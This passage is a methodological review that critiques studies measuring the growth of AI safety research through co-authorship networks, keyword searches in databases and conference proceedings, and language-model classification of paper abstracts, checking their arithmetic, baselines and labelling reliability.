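Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, as the fraction of co-author links that join two authors in the same category. They report 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. They take the overall figure to mean that over four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

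The three percentages don't seem to leave room for a mixed category. If 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within safety and all the others go to ethics, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 safety–safety links for every link across the divide. The same sum for ethics gives 2.14. The overall figure should then be

$$\frac{2.77+2.14}{2.77+2.14+1}=0.831$$

which is exactly what the study reports. The formula also reproduces the overall figure in every other row of the homophily table, to within rounding. So the calculation almost certainly used two categories of author and not three.

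About 17% of the links cross the divide between safety and ethics, so the two categories can't consist only of pure authors. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper with a safety keyword. Any paper they wrote together would contain neither kind of keyword, and the filter would have removed it. The most likely explanation is that the calculation assigned each mixed author to whichever side their keywords leaned towards, though the paper doesn't describe such a step. In that case, the 83.1% figure means that people who lean one way mostly write with others who lean the same way, and it doesn't show how many work on only one of the two topics.

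Some separation does seem to be real. If the same links joined authors at random, only about half would stay within a category. But that is too low a baseline, because two co-authors share at least one paper, which helps determine both of their labels. Suppose each paper were assigned to safety or ethics by a coin toss, and two people had three papers each, one of them joint. If each person took the label of most of their papers, their labels would match 62.5% of the time, even though neither had any preference about whom to work with.

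The study's significance tests don't address this problem. They use two null models, which are randomised versions of the network used to estimate what chance alone would produce. One shuffles the labels among authors, and the other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they connect to. Both remove the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels. A fairer test would shuffle the labels of papers and then derive the authors' labels again.

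### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The most connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and is therefore fragile.

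This concentration is much less striking when compared with the null models. With shuffled labels, the top 1% are still on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone, and would appear however one divided the authors. The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. Removing the 200 best-connected authors lowers the figure for the top 5% to 50.8% in the real network, 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with rewired links. These numbers show the opposite of the paper's claim that the real network decays far faster than the null models.

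Reachability is the fraction of author pairs that a chain of a given length can connect. One hop is one co-authorship.

| Maximum hops | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that 16.9% of cross-field pairs are connected at five hops, below the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. But pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often, at 15.0%. At seven hops, the gap between cross-field pairs and the same-field average is only one percentage point and not statistically significant. If safety and ethics were two separate communities, pairs within either field should be easier to connect than cross-field pairs. Beyond three hops, that is true only of safety.

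The 21.5% benchmark may also be too high. The five-hop rates in the table average about 18.6% over all pairs of pure authors. The shuffle's higher rate suggests that it also moved labels onto mixed authors, who probably have more papers and connections. The shortfall is less than two points when measured against 18.6%.

On this evidence, authors tend to write with people who use similar vocabulary, and close ties are less common across the divide than on either side of it. But half the regular authors in the network use both vocabularies, so "schism" is too strong a word.

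A co-authorship network records who publishes with whom, which paper counts do not. If split by year, it could show whether new safety authors first publish with established safety researchers, with people from fairness or robustness, or only with one another. Roytburg and Miller's network cannot show this as it stands, because it pools all six years and lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. It also leaves out the 78% of authors with a single paper, a group that would include almost everyone who entered the field in the final year.

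## Keyword counts in databases, on arXiv and at conferences

CSET used keywords to choose the clusters for both of its citation maps, and most of ETO's labelling functions searched for particular words. Other teams have counted keywords more directly. This takes much less work, but many of the words that safety researchers use also have other meanings.

### Thirteen words for trustworthiness

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) examined how badly keywords can mislead. They searched 2.3 million AI papers for 13 terms from NIST's risk framework and found at least one in 14% of them. They left out "valid" and "accurate", which are also in the framework, because almost all AI research aims for accurate results. Including them would have raised the share without adding any research on trustworthy AI.

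*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the study, reports some of the counts for individual terms. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability and 276 mentioned accountability. Since 88% of the papers used just one of the 13 terms, the overall trend mainly reflects the most common terms, and a fivefold increase in research on accountability would barely have changed the total.

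Probasco and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most-cited papers from 2021 for each term, 650 in all, to find out what researchers meant by the terms.

| Word | What the 50 most-cited papers meant by it |
|---|---|
| Safety | About half meant the safety of an AI system, and half used AI to make something else safer |
| Security | About half applied AI to security problems, eight used the word in passing, and the rest meant the security of AI |
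| Reliability | More than half meant the reliability of AI, and about a third used AI to make something else more reliable |
| Resilience | Two-thirds meant the resilience of AI, and about a third used AI to make something else more resilient |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds meant a technical quantity, and the rest meant unfair bias or ways to address it |
| Privacy | The vast majority meant protecting the data of users or devices |
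| Fairness | Most meant fairness in NIST's sense |

One of the "safety" papers was about detecting whether workers are wearing safety helmets. The technical uses of "bias" included "inductive bias", the assumptions built into a learning method, and the "weights and biases" that a neural network adjusts during training. The executive summary is more optimistic than these findings. It states that most of the "security" papers fit NIST's definition, but according to the detailed reading, at most 17 of the 50 do. It also describes researchers as evenly split over "bias".

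A search for "safety" would therefore have a precision of only about 50%, at least among highly cited papers, even under NIST's broad definition. About a third of the "safety" papers dealt with autonomous vehicles, so a boom in research on self-driving cars would look like a boom in AI safety. The number of papers with at least one of the 13 terms grew faster than AI research as a whole, especially after 2016. But the team read papers from only one year, so their results can't show whether the irrelevant fraction was growing or shrinking.

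Conferences may have encouraged researchers to use these words. Probasco and colleagues also checked the calls for papers and official topic lists of 11 leading AI conferences. "Fairness" appeared at none of them in 2019 and at six in 2023, while "transparency" went from none to five and "safety" from none to two. The zeros for 2019 may be slightly too low, since NeurIPS already had a subject area called "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" that year. AAAI, a large general AI conference, requires authors to choose keywords from a set list. The list included two of the terms in 2019 and ten in 2021, the year AAAI added "safety". A count based on those keywords would find no AAAI papers on safety before 2021, even if researchers were already studying it.

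### Responsible AI papers at six conferences

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The series runs from 2019 to 2025, so it includes the years after ChatGPT's release. "Responsible AI" here covers privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. Four of the conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) accept all kinds of AI research, while FAccT and AIES are smaller and focus on social and ethical issues in AI.

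According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the conferences it tracks accepted 329 responsible AI papers in 2019, 696 in 2022 and 1,521 in 2025.

| Subtopic | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 | 2.2 times |
| Fairness and bias | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 | 2.7 times |
| Transparency and explainability | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 | 1.8 times |
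| Privacy and data governance | 92 (calculated) | 213 | 186 | 248 | 2.7 times |
| All responsible AI papers | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 | 2.2 times |

The subtopics add up to more than the total because a paper can belong to several of them.

Security and safety, which Stanford HAI describes as the largest and fastest-growing area, gained the most papers but grew more slowly than privacy from 2024 to 2025 (23% versus 33%). It was also the largest area every year from 2019 to 2022, before transparency overtook it for one year.

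The growth of security and safety relative to the rest of responsible AI depends heavily on the starting year. Its share of all subtopic labels rose from 25% in 2023 to 37% in 2025, but it was also 37% in 2022 and 47% in 2019. Since 2022, the last year before ChatGPT could have affected publications, security and safety has grown at the same rate as the rest of responsible AI.

The total number of responsible AI papers grew 2.2-fold between 2022 and 2025, roughly keeping pace with the number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which grew about 2.5-fold. In 2025, responsible AI made up 7.6% to 8.0% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences. Stanford HAI says this share has been flat since 2019, although narrower counts at some of the same conferences have risen steeply.

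The yearly figures vary more than "flat" suggests. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) showed the share of responsible AI papers at NeurIPS falling from 13.8% in 2023 to 9.0% in 2024, while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. The share at AAAI then fell from about 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. NeurIPS and ICML publish similar work by many of the same people, so errors in the count or changes in how the team collected the papers seem more likely than real shifts in opposite directions. The series is still good evidence that the share of responsible AI papers, defined this way, did not grow several-fold, but it is too noisy to rule out a rise or fall of a third.

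The 2025 edition also describes the shares as accepted papers "relative to total submissions". This must be a slip, because NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, and 8% of those would be about 1,700 papers, more than the total for all six conferences.

### What the keyword list catches

Stanford HAI's team collected papers from conference websites and repositories and searched them for the keywords listed in its report's appendix. People then checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model classified the rest as relevant or not based on their titles and abstracts. These checks should remove many of the irrelevant papers that a raw search like Georgetown's returns, but they can't recover papers that contain none of the keywords. Stanford HAI doesn't report precision or recall.

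The keywords for security and safety include "safety", "security", "attacks", "adversarial attack", "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection". Most papers on making chatbots ignore their safety training would probably match "attacks" or "safety". But the list omits "alignment", "misalignment", "reward hacking" and "deception", so a paper on how models learn unintended goals would be counted only if it used one of the listed keywords. The list also omits "robustness", although the report treats robustness as a dimension of responsible AI.

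The transparency category includes interpretability, "causality" and "causal reasoning". Much research on causality is about inferring causes from data and has little to do with making AI transparent. The category's growth from 231 papers to 405 is therefore a poor measure of growth in interpretability research. Machine unlearning, which removes particular data or knowledge from a trained model, is counted under privacy, although some researchers use it to remove dangerous knowledge.

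The two specialised conferences offer a rough test of the keyword method's recall. Nearly all papers at FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, should count as responsible AI under Stanford HAI's definition, but the method identified only 67% of the conference's papers in 2025. At AIES, the conference on AI, ethics and society, it identified 55%, down from 63% a year earlier. The keyword list doesn't include "accountability", which probably explains part of the gap. The method may well miss a larger share of relevant papers at general conferences, where authors have less reason to use the standard vocabulary.

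The 2025 count may also use a different method from the earlier ones. The yearly totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the 2025 and 2026 editions, so the team seems to have carried them over rather than recounting. If it changed the keywords or the language-model check between editions, the 19% growth from 2024 to 2025 partly reflects that change.

### The reversal between the US and China

The AI Index's country figures changed far more abruptly than its totals. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of responsible AI papers from the US at the six conferences fell by half, from 788 to 394, while China's rose from 322 to 812. The share of papers involving the US therefore fell from about 62% to 26%, and the share involving China rose from 25% to 53%.

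Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in number of AI publications and share of citations. That lead could explain why China's count is high or rising, but not why the US count would halve in a single year when the conferences accepted 243 more responsible AI papers than the year before.

Part of the change is probably real, since China's output of safety articles also grew faster than that of the US in ETO's data. But ETO's figures work out to growth of about 36% a year for China and 11% for the US between 2019 and 2024, while the AI Index shows China's output rising 152% in one year and US output falling 50%.

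A change in method could produce a swing of this size. A team might credit a paper to its first author's country one year and to all its authors' countries the next, switch to a different source for affiliations, or be missing affiliations for one conference. Stanford HAI doesn't explain how it assigned papers to countries in either year, so readers can't tell from its account whether any of these happened. ETO's new system for matching authors to countries seems to have lowered its US count in a similar way. Reassigning the 2024 and 2025 papers to countries with a single method would show how much of the reversal is real. Until someone does this, the reversal is poor evidence that American researchers turned away from the subject.

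### The phrase "AI safety" in Scopus

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a much narrower search than Juric and colleagues, who had run thirteen queries. Its single Scopus query, for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, returned 608 documents dated from 1995 to 20 June 2025.

| Year | Documents |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 |
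| 2018 | 19 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025, to 20 June | 120 |

The count levelled off in 2021 and 2022 and more than quadrupled over the next two years. If documents kept arriving at the same pace, the total for 2025 would be about 255. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having contributed to the increase.

Azmi and colleagues report raw counts, but general growth in AI research can't account for a rise this steep. At its average growth rate, even cs.AI, the fastest-growing of the arXiv categories compared earlier, would have doubled in two years. The number of papers using one of the two phrases therefore seems to have grown about twice as fast as the number in that category. Over the same two years, the number of security and safety papers in the AI Index grew only 1.8-fold. The phrases may have spread faster than the research,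 or the research they describe may have grown faster than work on security and adversarial attacks. The Scopus data can't distinguish between these explanations, because a paper that uses "AI safety" in 2024 counts as new even if it would have used "robust" in 2021.

The query misses most of the field. It found 445 documents from 2019 to 2024, less than 1% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles in ETO's latest edition for those years. Much of the gap comes from ETO's broad definition, but the query also found little of the work that almost anyone would call AI safety. It found only 17 papers in the NeurIPS proceedings and eight in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, the series that publishes ICML. ICLR is not among the sources with at least four documents. The most common source was *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a large series of conference volumes, with 50 documents.

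With numbers this small, one person can distort the rankings. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie as the most productive institutions, with 25 documents each. Louisville's position comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI and is himself an author of 25 documents. Google and DeepMind have seven each. The ranking covers only publications that use the phrase and appear in Scopus, and company researchers often publish elsewhere.

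Some of the documents are irrelevant too, even though the team screened them. The 20 most-cited include a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries and a paper on generating realistic traffic scenarios. Another describes an explainable AI framework whose acronym, SAFE-AI, presumably matched "safe AI". The 608 documents also include an erratum and 15 conference reviews, which summarize proceedings.

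Azmi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on specific wording and a single database, and that it was sometimes unclear which documents to include. The US accounts for 37% of their documents, the UK for 19% and China for only 8%. China's share is 12% in ETO's count and 53% in the AI Index's figures for 2025. These sources differ in years, coverage and definition, but China's share may be low in Scopus partly because Chinese researchers more often describe similar work as security, robustness or trustworthy AI.

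### Searching arXiv

arXiv should be a better place to look, because researchers post papers there quickly and anyone can search the titles and abstracts. Even so, no team seems to have published a careful arXiv-wide series for "AI safety", "alignment", "jailbreak" or "trustworthy". Raw counts are easy to produce, but each word has a problem that would need hand-checking.

"Alignment" is the most ambiguous term. Researchers also use it for matching words between two languages, captions to images, and one DNA sequence to another. Authors can add "trustworthy" to almost any application, which is also the weakness of Georgetown's 13 terms. "Jailbreak", a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, is more precise, but hardly anyone used the word in this sense before chatbots became popular, so the count starts near zero and its growth multiple would mean little. "AI safety" would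 probably have high precision but low recall on arXiv, as it does in Scopus.

Counts of a technical term can mislead even when the term's meaning is clear. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an approximate arXiv count for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. The count rose from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, or 71-fold. arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, would have grown less than fivefold in four years at its own average growth rate.

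The essay attributes the increase to RLHF changing from a safety topic into standard practice. Safety researchers had helped develop the method to make systems follow human intentions, and companies then adopted it to make chatbots more useful. It was reasonable to include "RLHF" in a list of safety keywords in 2021, but by 2025 the same list would mostly find papers on ordinary model training. This problem differs from relabelling because keyword counts include these papers even if the researchers don't call their work safety.

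A citation search avoids some of the problems with keyword searches. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, started with about 350 known safety papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then confidently classified roughly 3,000 of those as AI safety papers. According to the post, the choice of starting papers biases the result, and the method underrepresents work that is not on arXiv, such as blog posts.

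The collection is useful for finding papers, but its yearly totals would be a poor measure of growth. A paper from 2020 can only cite starting papers that existed by then, while one from 2025 can cite nearly all of them. The number of papers that pass the three-citation test would therefore rise over time even if researchers wrote the same number of safety papers every year.

A more reliable arXiv series would need to hand-label a sample from each year and report shares of a stated category. It should also use the first version of each abstract, because authors can revise a paper years after posting it. A search of current abstracts could find "AI safety" in a 2021 paper whose author added the phrase in 2024.

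## Conference papers sorted by language models

A keyword search for "alignment" returns papers about human values along with papers about matching up two images, but a person reading the abstracts can usually separate them. Language models now make it practical to do this kind of reading for every paper at a large conference. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), a survey of language model research at 77 computer science conferences, gives two reasons for replacing keywords this way: a relevant paper may contain none of the chosen words, and a complete list is hard to write in advance for a field that changes quickly. The survey team instead wrote a prompt describing which papers should count and had a language model apply it.

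The method also helps measure growth, because one model with one prompt can label papers from every year at once. This avoids the changes between editions that make the AI Index hard to interpret. But the collection described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used two versions of Claude. The cheaper one read about 70% of the papers and the more expensive one read the rest, because the author switched partway through to save money.

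Someone still has to write the definition, and the model can classify papers only by how their authors present them. If authors add a sentence about AI safety to an otherwise ordinary abstract, the model may move the paper into the safety class, so this method doesn't solve the problem of relabelling. A definition written in 2026 may also fit recent papers better than older ones.

Labelling errors can change a study's conclusions as well as its totals. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with the smallest. Wrong conclusions were most common when the true result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, and less common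 when the true effect was large. Newer models probably do better, but the pattern is still useful for interpreting counts of safety papers. A several-fold rise should still be visible despite a fair number of labelling errors, but a narrow lead of one topic over another may not be.

### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

In 2026, a team used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model assigned it to one of four categories: AI safety (limited to frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

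| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the true growth was half as large. From 2022, a slightly safer baseline, the share grew 6.3-fold by 2025 and 8.7-fold by 2026.

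The missing NeurIPS papers affect the 2026 count much more than the share, since the team found similar shares at all three conferences. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 12,249 papers, and ICLR and ICML accepted the other 7,000 or so. If 6.1% of those 7,000 were about safety, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML rose from roughly 430 to 999 in one year. The table shows an increase of only a third because its 2025 count includes NeurIPS.

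Stanford HAI's keyword-based count of security and safety papers at six conferences grew 2.2-fold between 2022 and 2025, from 285 to 641, while the language model's count at three of those conferences grew 15.5-fold. The keyword count started higher than the language model's because it included ordinary security research and attacks on all kinds of models. It ended lower partly because HAI's keyword list doesn't include "alignment" and HAI counts interpretability under transparency.

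The three-conference team published its prompt and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check individual labels. It revised the prompt to suit its criteria but reported no precision or recall in its write-up. The team notes that its corpus omits workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It measured how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, which could change even if the total amount of safety research did not.

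The number of accepted safety papers depends on reviewers' preferences as well as on how many are submitted. Overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, but safety papers could still have become more likely to be accepted than others. A count of safety submissions would separate the two effects.

### Ten venues and two rounds of labelling

Silva and Oduro used a larger corpus of 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025. It covers the same three conferences plus AAAI, three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They chose a narrow definition of AI safety because AI companies use it in their safety policies, and they included research on how highly capable models work.

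In the first round, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assigned every paper to safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose safety or ethics when unsure, since a second round could remove irrelevant papers but couldn't recover missing ones. This left 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers.

In the second round, Silva and Oduro ran a later version of the model on the same titles and abstracts with a much longer prompt. It classified safety or ethics as the paper's main goal, one of its equal goals, or a side note. They dropped the papers in which it was a side note, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. The model could also flag papers misclassified in the first round, but they did not apply these corrections.

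The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 126 (0.7%) in 2021 and 2022 combined. The count then rose to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but the total number of accepted papers almost tripled, so the share of ethics papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%.

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025 by only 69, a lead that labelling errors could easily reverse. The lead is much larger at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where Silva and Oduro counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

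### How the second round affects measured growth

Silva and Oduro tested the labels by giving samples of papers and the same prompts to Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper in the first round. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89. In the second round, they agreed on 85% of decisions about whether the topic was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46.

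Part of the reason for the low kappa is that most papers passed, so two models would often agree by chance. The figures also suggest that Gemma was much more lenient. If $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\frac{0.85-p_e}{1-p_e}=0.46$$

which gives $p_e \approx 0.72$. DeepSeek passed 77% of papers. If Gemma passed a fraction $q$, chance agreement would be $0.77q+0.23(1-q)$, and setting this equal to 0.72 gives $q \approx 0.91$. Almost all the disagreements must then have been about papers that DeepSeek rejected and Gemma would have kept. Using Gemma for the second round would have added over a thousand papers to the safety and ethics totals.

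Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing the second round was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-round share in every year. They conclude that the trend doesn't depend on the lenient first round. That is true of the absolute rise, which is about six percentage points in both rounds, but not of the growth multiple. With a gap of 1.5 points, the first-round share rose fourfold, from about 2.0% to 7.9%, while the second-round share rose 13-fold.

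The 13-fold figure is probably closer to the truth under the paper's definition, since one would expect a constant gap if the first round wrongly kept a steady fraction of irrelevant papers each year. One of the two authors also read the title and abstract in all 131 cases where the models disagreed on an important label, and sided with DeepSeek in 96. On the side-note question, the reviewer sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases. In the first round, DeepSeek was right in only 12 of 30 cases, and in the other 18 it kept papers it should have dropped.

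Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this review has limits. One author did it alone, and it could not catch papers that both models misclassified. The 13-fold multiple also depends heavily on the 34 safety papers from 2020, and the sample would have included only a handful of them. The six-point rise is therefore much better established than the multiple.

### Why the two counts agree

The two counts give very similar shares. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in both for 2023. Their share rose to 4.2% at the three conferences and 4.0% at the ten venues in 2024, then to 6.1% and 6.4% in 2025. In both counts, the share rose most between 2023 and 2024.

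That timing fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The ICLR 2023 submission deadline was before the release, and the ICML 2023 deadline was only about two months after it. The year 2024 was the first in which all three conferences could include projects that researchers started after using ChatGPT. The number of papers Azmi and colleagues found by searching Scopus for "AI safety" and "safe AI" also more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, which is useful support because they used a different method and mostly different papers.

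The agreement between the two language-model counts is much weaker support. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS provide 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 both teams have the same number of accepted papers from them. Both teams also used DeepSeek models and showed them only titles and abstracts.

The two studies also use nearly the same categories. Both call their safety class "frontier & misalignment", differing only in capitalization, and both group truthfulness, reliability and "XAI" (explainable AI) into one class. All 17 of the three-conference study's safety subjects appear among Silva and Oduro's 19.

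It is unclear whether one team built on the other's work. Silva and Oduro don't cite the three-conference count, and they describe their subjects as adapted from published research agendas. But this many matching names are unlikely to be a coincidence. The teams may have used a common source, or one may have adapted the other's prompt. In either case, the second result mostly shows that similar instructions and models give similar totals on overlapping papers, not that the totals are right.

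A second model from another company is a better but still limited check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among accurate models and among models with shared characteristics. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, even though the models had no publicly stated connection.

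Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem when one model gives the same answer repeatedly. The answers came from 53 people who had put each of their exam questions to a model 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. These were older models answering exam questions, and sorting abstracts is probably easier. But if DeepSeek and Gemma both misread a certain kind of paper in the same way, their high kappa would not reveal the error.

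Human labels would be more informative than a third model. Baumann and colleagues found that analyses using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for analyses that combined human and model labels without correction.

### What the safety papers study

Both teams also assigned each safety paper to one main subject.

| Main subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
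|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 (4%) |
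| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (2%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents reason and pursue goals) | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1%) | 21 (1%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | 13 (0.6%) |
| Control (limiting the harm a system could do even if it is misaligned) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
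| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (less than 0.1%) |
| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (less than 0.1%) |

Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming make up 60% of safety papers in the first count and 72% in the second. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25% of papers in both counts, but the split between them differs, apparently because the models classified borderline papers differently. Comparisons between closely related subjects are therefore unreliable, even when the overall totals match.

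Silva and Oduro note that control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk account for only 28 papers, or 1.3% of their total. They conclude that little published research addresses the catastrophic risks that are central to the public case for AI safety. The same four subjects account for 101 papers, or 4.3%, in the three-conference count. Some of the difference may come from the 2026 papers, which make up more than two-fifths of that count.

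The figure of 28 probably understates research on catastrophic risk. Each paper has only one main subject, so a study of attacks that get a model to explain how to make a weapon would probably count as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also excluded the conferences' datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, where many evaluation papers appear. Neither team included AI companies' reports about their own models, where the companies publish much of their work on dangerous capabilities. Still, it seems clear that very few main-track papers have control or dangerous capabilities as their main subject.

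The mix of subjects also changed. By Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while subjects that involve attacking, constraining or evaluating models grew from 18% to 60%. The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, at six of 34 in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that the subject "almost disappeared", but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the number of papers on other subjects grew.

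The early mix of subjects is uncertain. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 in the three-conference count, while Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and monitoring already made up more than half of the papers in 2020. There were so few papers in those years that different conferences and a few borderline labels could explain the disagreement. The disagreement also makes growth multiples for single subjects even less reliable than those for safety as a whole.

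### Harm to people, and race

Silva and Oduro collected these data to test an argument about race. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, the dominant definition of AI safety does something similar by determining whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They specified in advance which results would contradict their expectations.

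They found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 94% use automated metrics and about 1% include studies of people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, none as the main topic, and no safety abstract refers to Black or African-diaspora communities by name. More than half of the 254 safety and ethics papers that focus on race appeared at the three ethics venues, which publish only 2.5% of the corpus.

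Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of these results follow partly from the definitions. They generally classed social bias in language models as ethics, so most papers on racial bias could not count as safety. Their measure of harm also excludes papers that mention only catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content". A paper on stopping a model from helping someone cause a pandemic might therefore not count as mentioning harm to people.

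The words authors use for racial harm are better evidence, because the model recorded them separately from each paper's class. Only three of the 254 abstracts describe racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others show that toxicity filters or alignment training disadvantage speakers of African American English, but still present this as an ethics problem. Since methods meant to make AI safer cause this harm, it seems reasonable to expect safety researchers to study it too. The counts support the claim that the two literatures are largely separate on race, but they can't test the paper's historical explanation, which traces ideas in the AI safety movement to eugenics.

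### Papers from companies and universities

Conference proceedings omit research that companies publish only on their own websites. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) includes some of it by combining OpenAlex records with papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. The study, published by the Social Science Research Council, covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities.

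The study first kept papers that contained at least one word from a long list, including "safety", "evaluation", "risk" and "control", which roughly halved the collection. It then used an OpenAI model to pick out the papers that were really about safety and reliability, which left 1,178 of the original 9,439. As with Stanford HAI's method, the keyword step excluded relevant papers that used other words. The study would be hard to repeat exactly because it names the model as o3-mini in the main text, "o4-mini" in the description of the filter and "4o-mini" under a chart of the categories.

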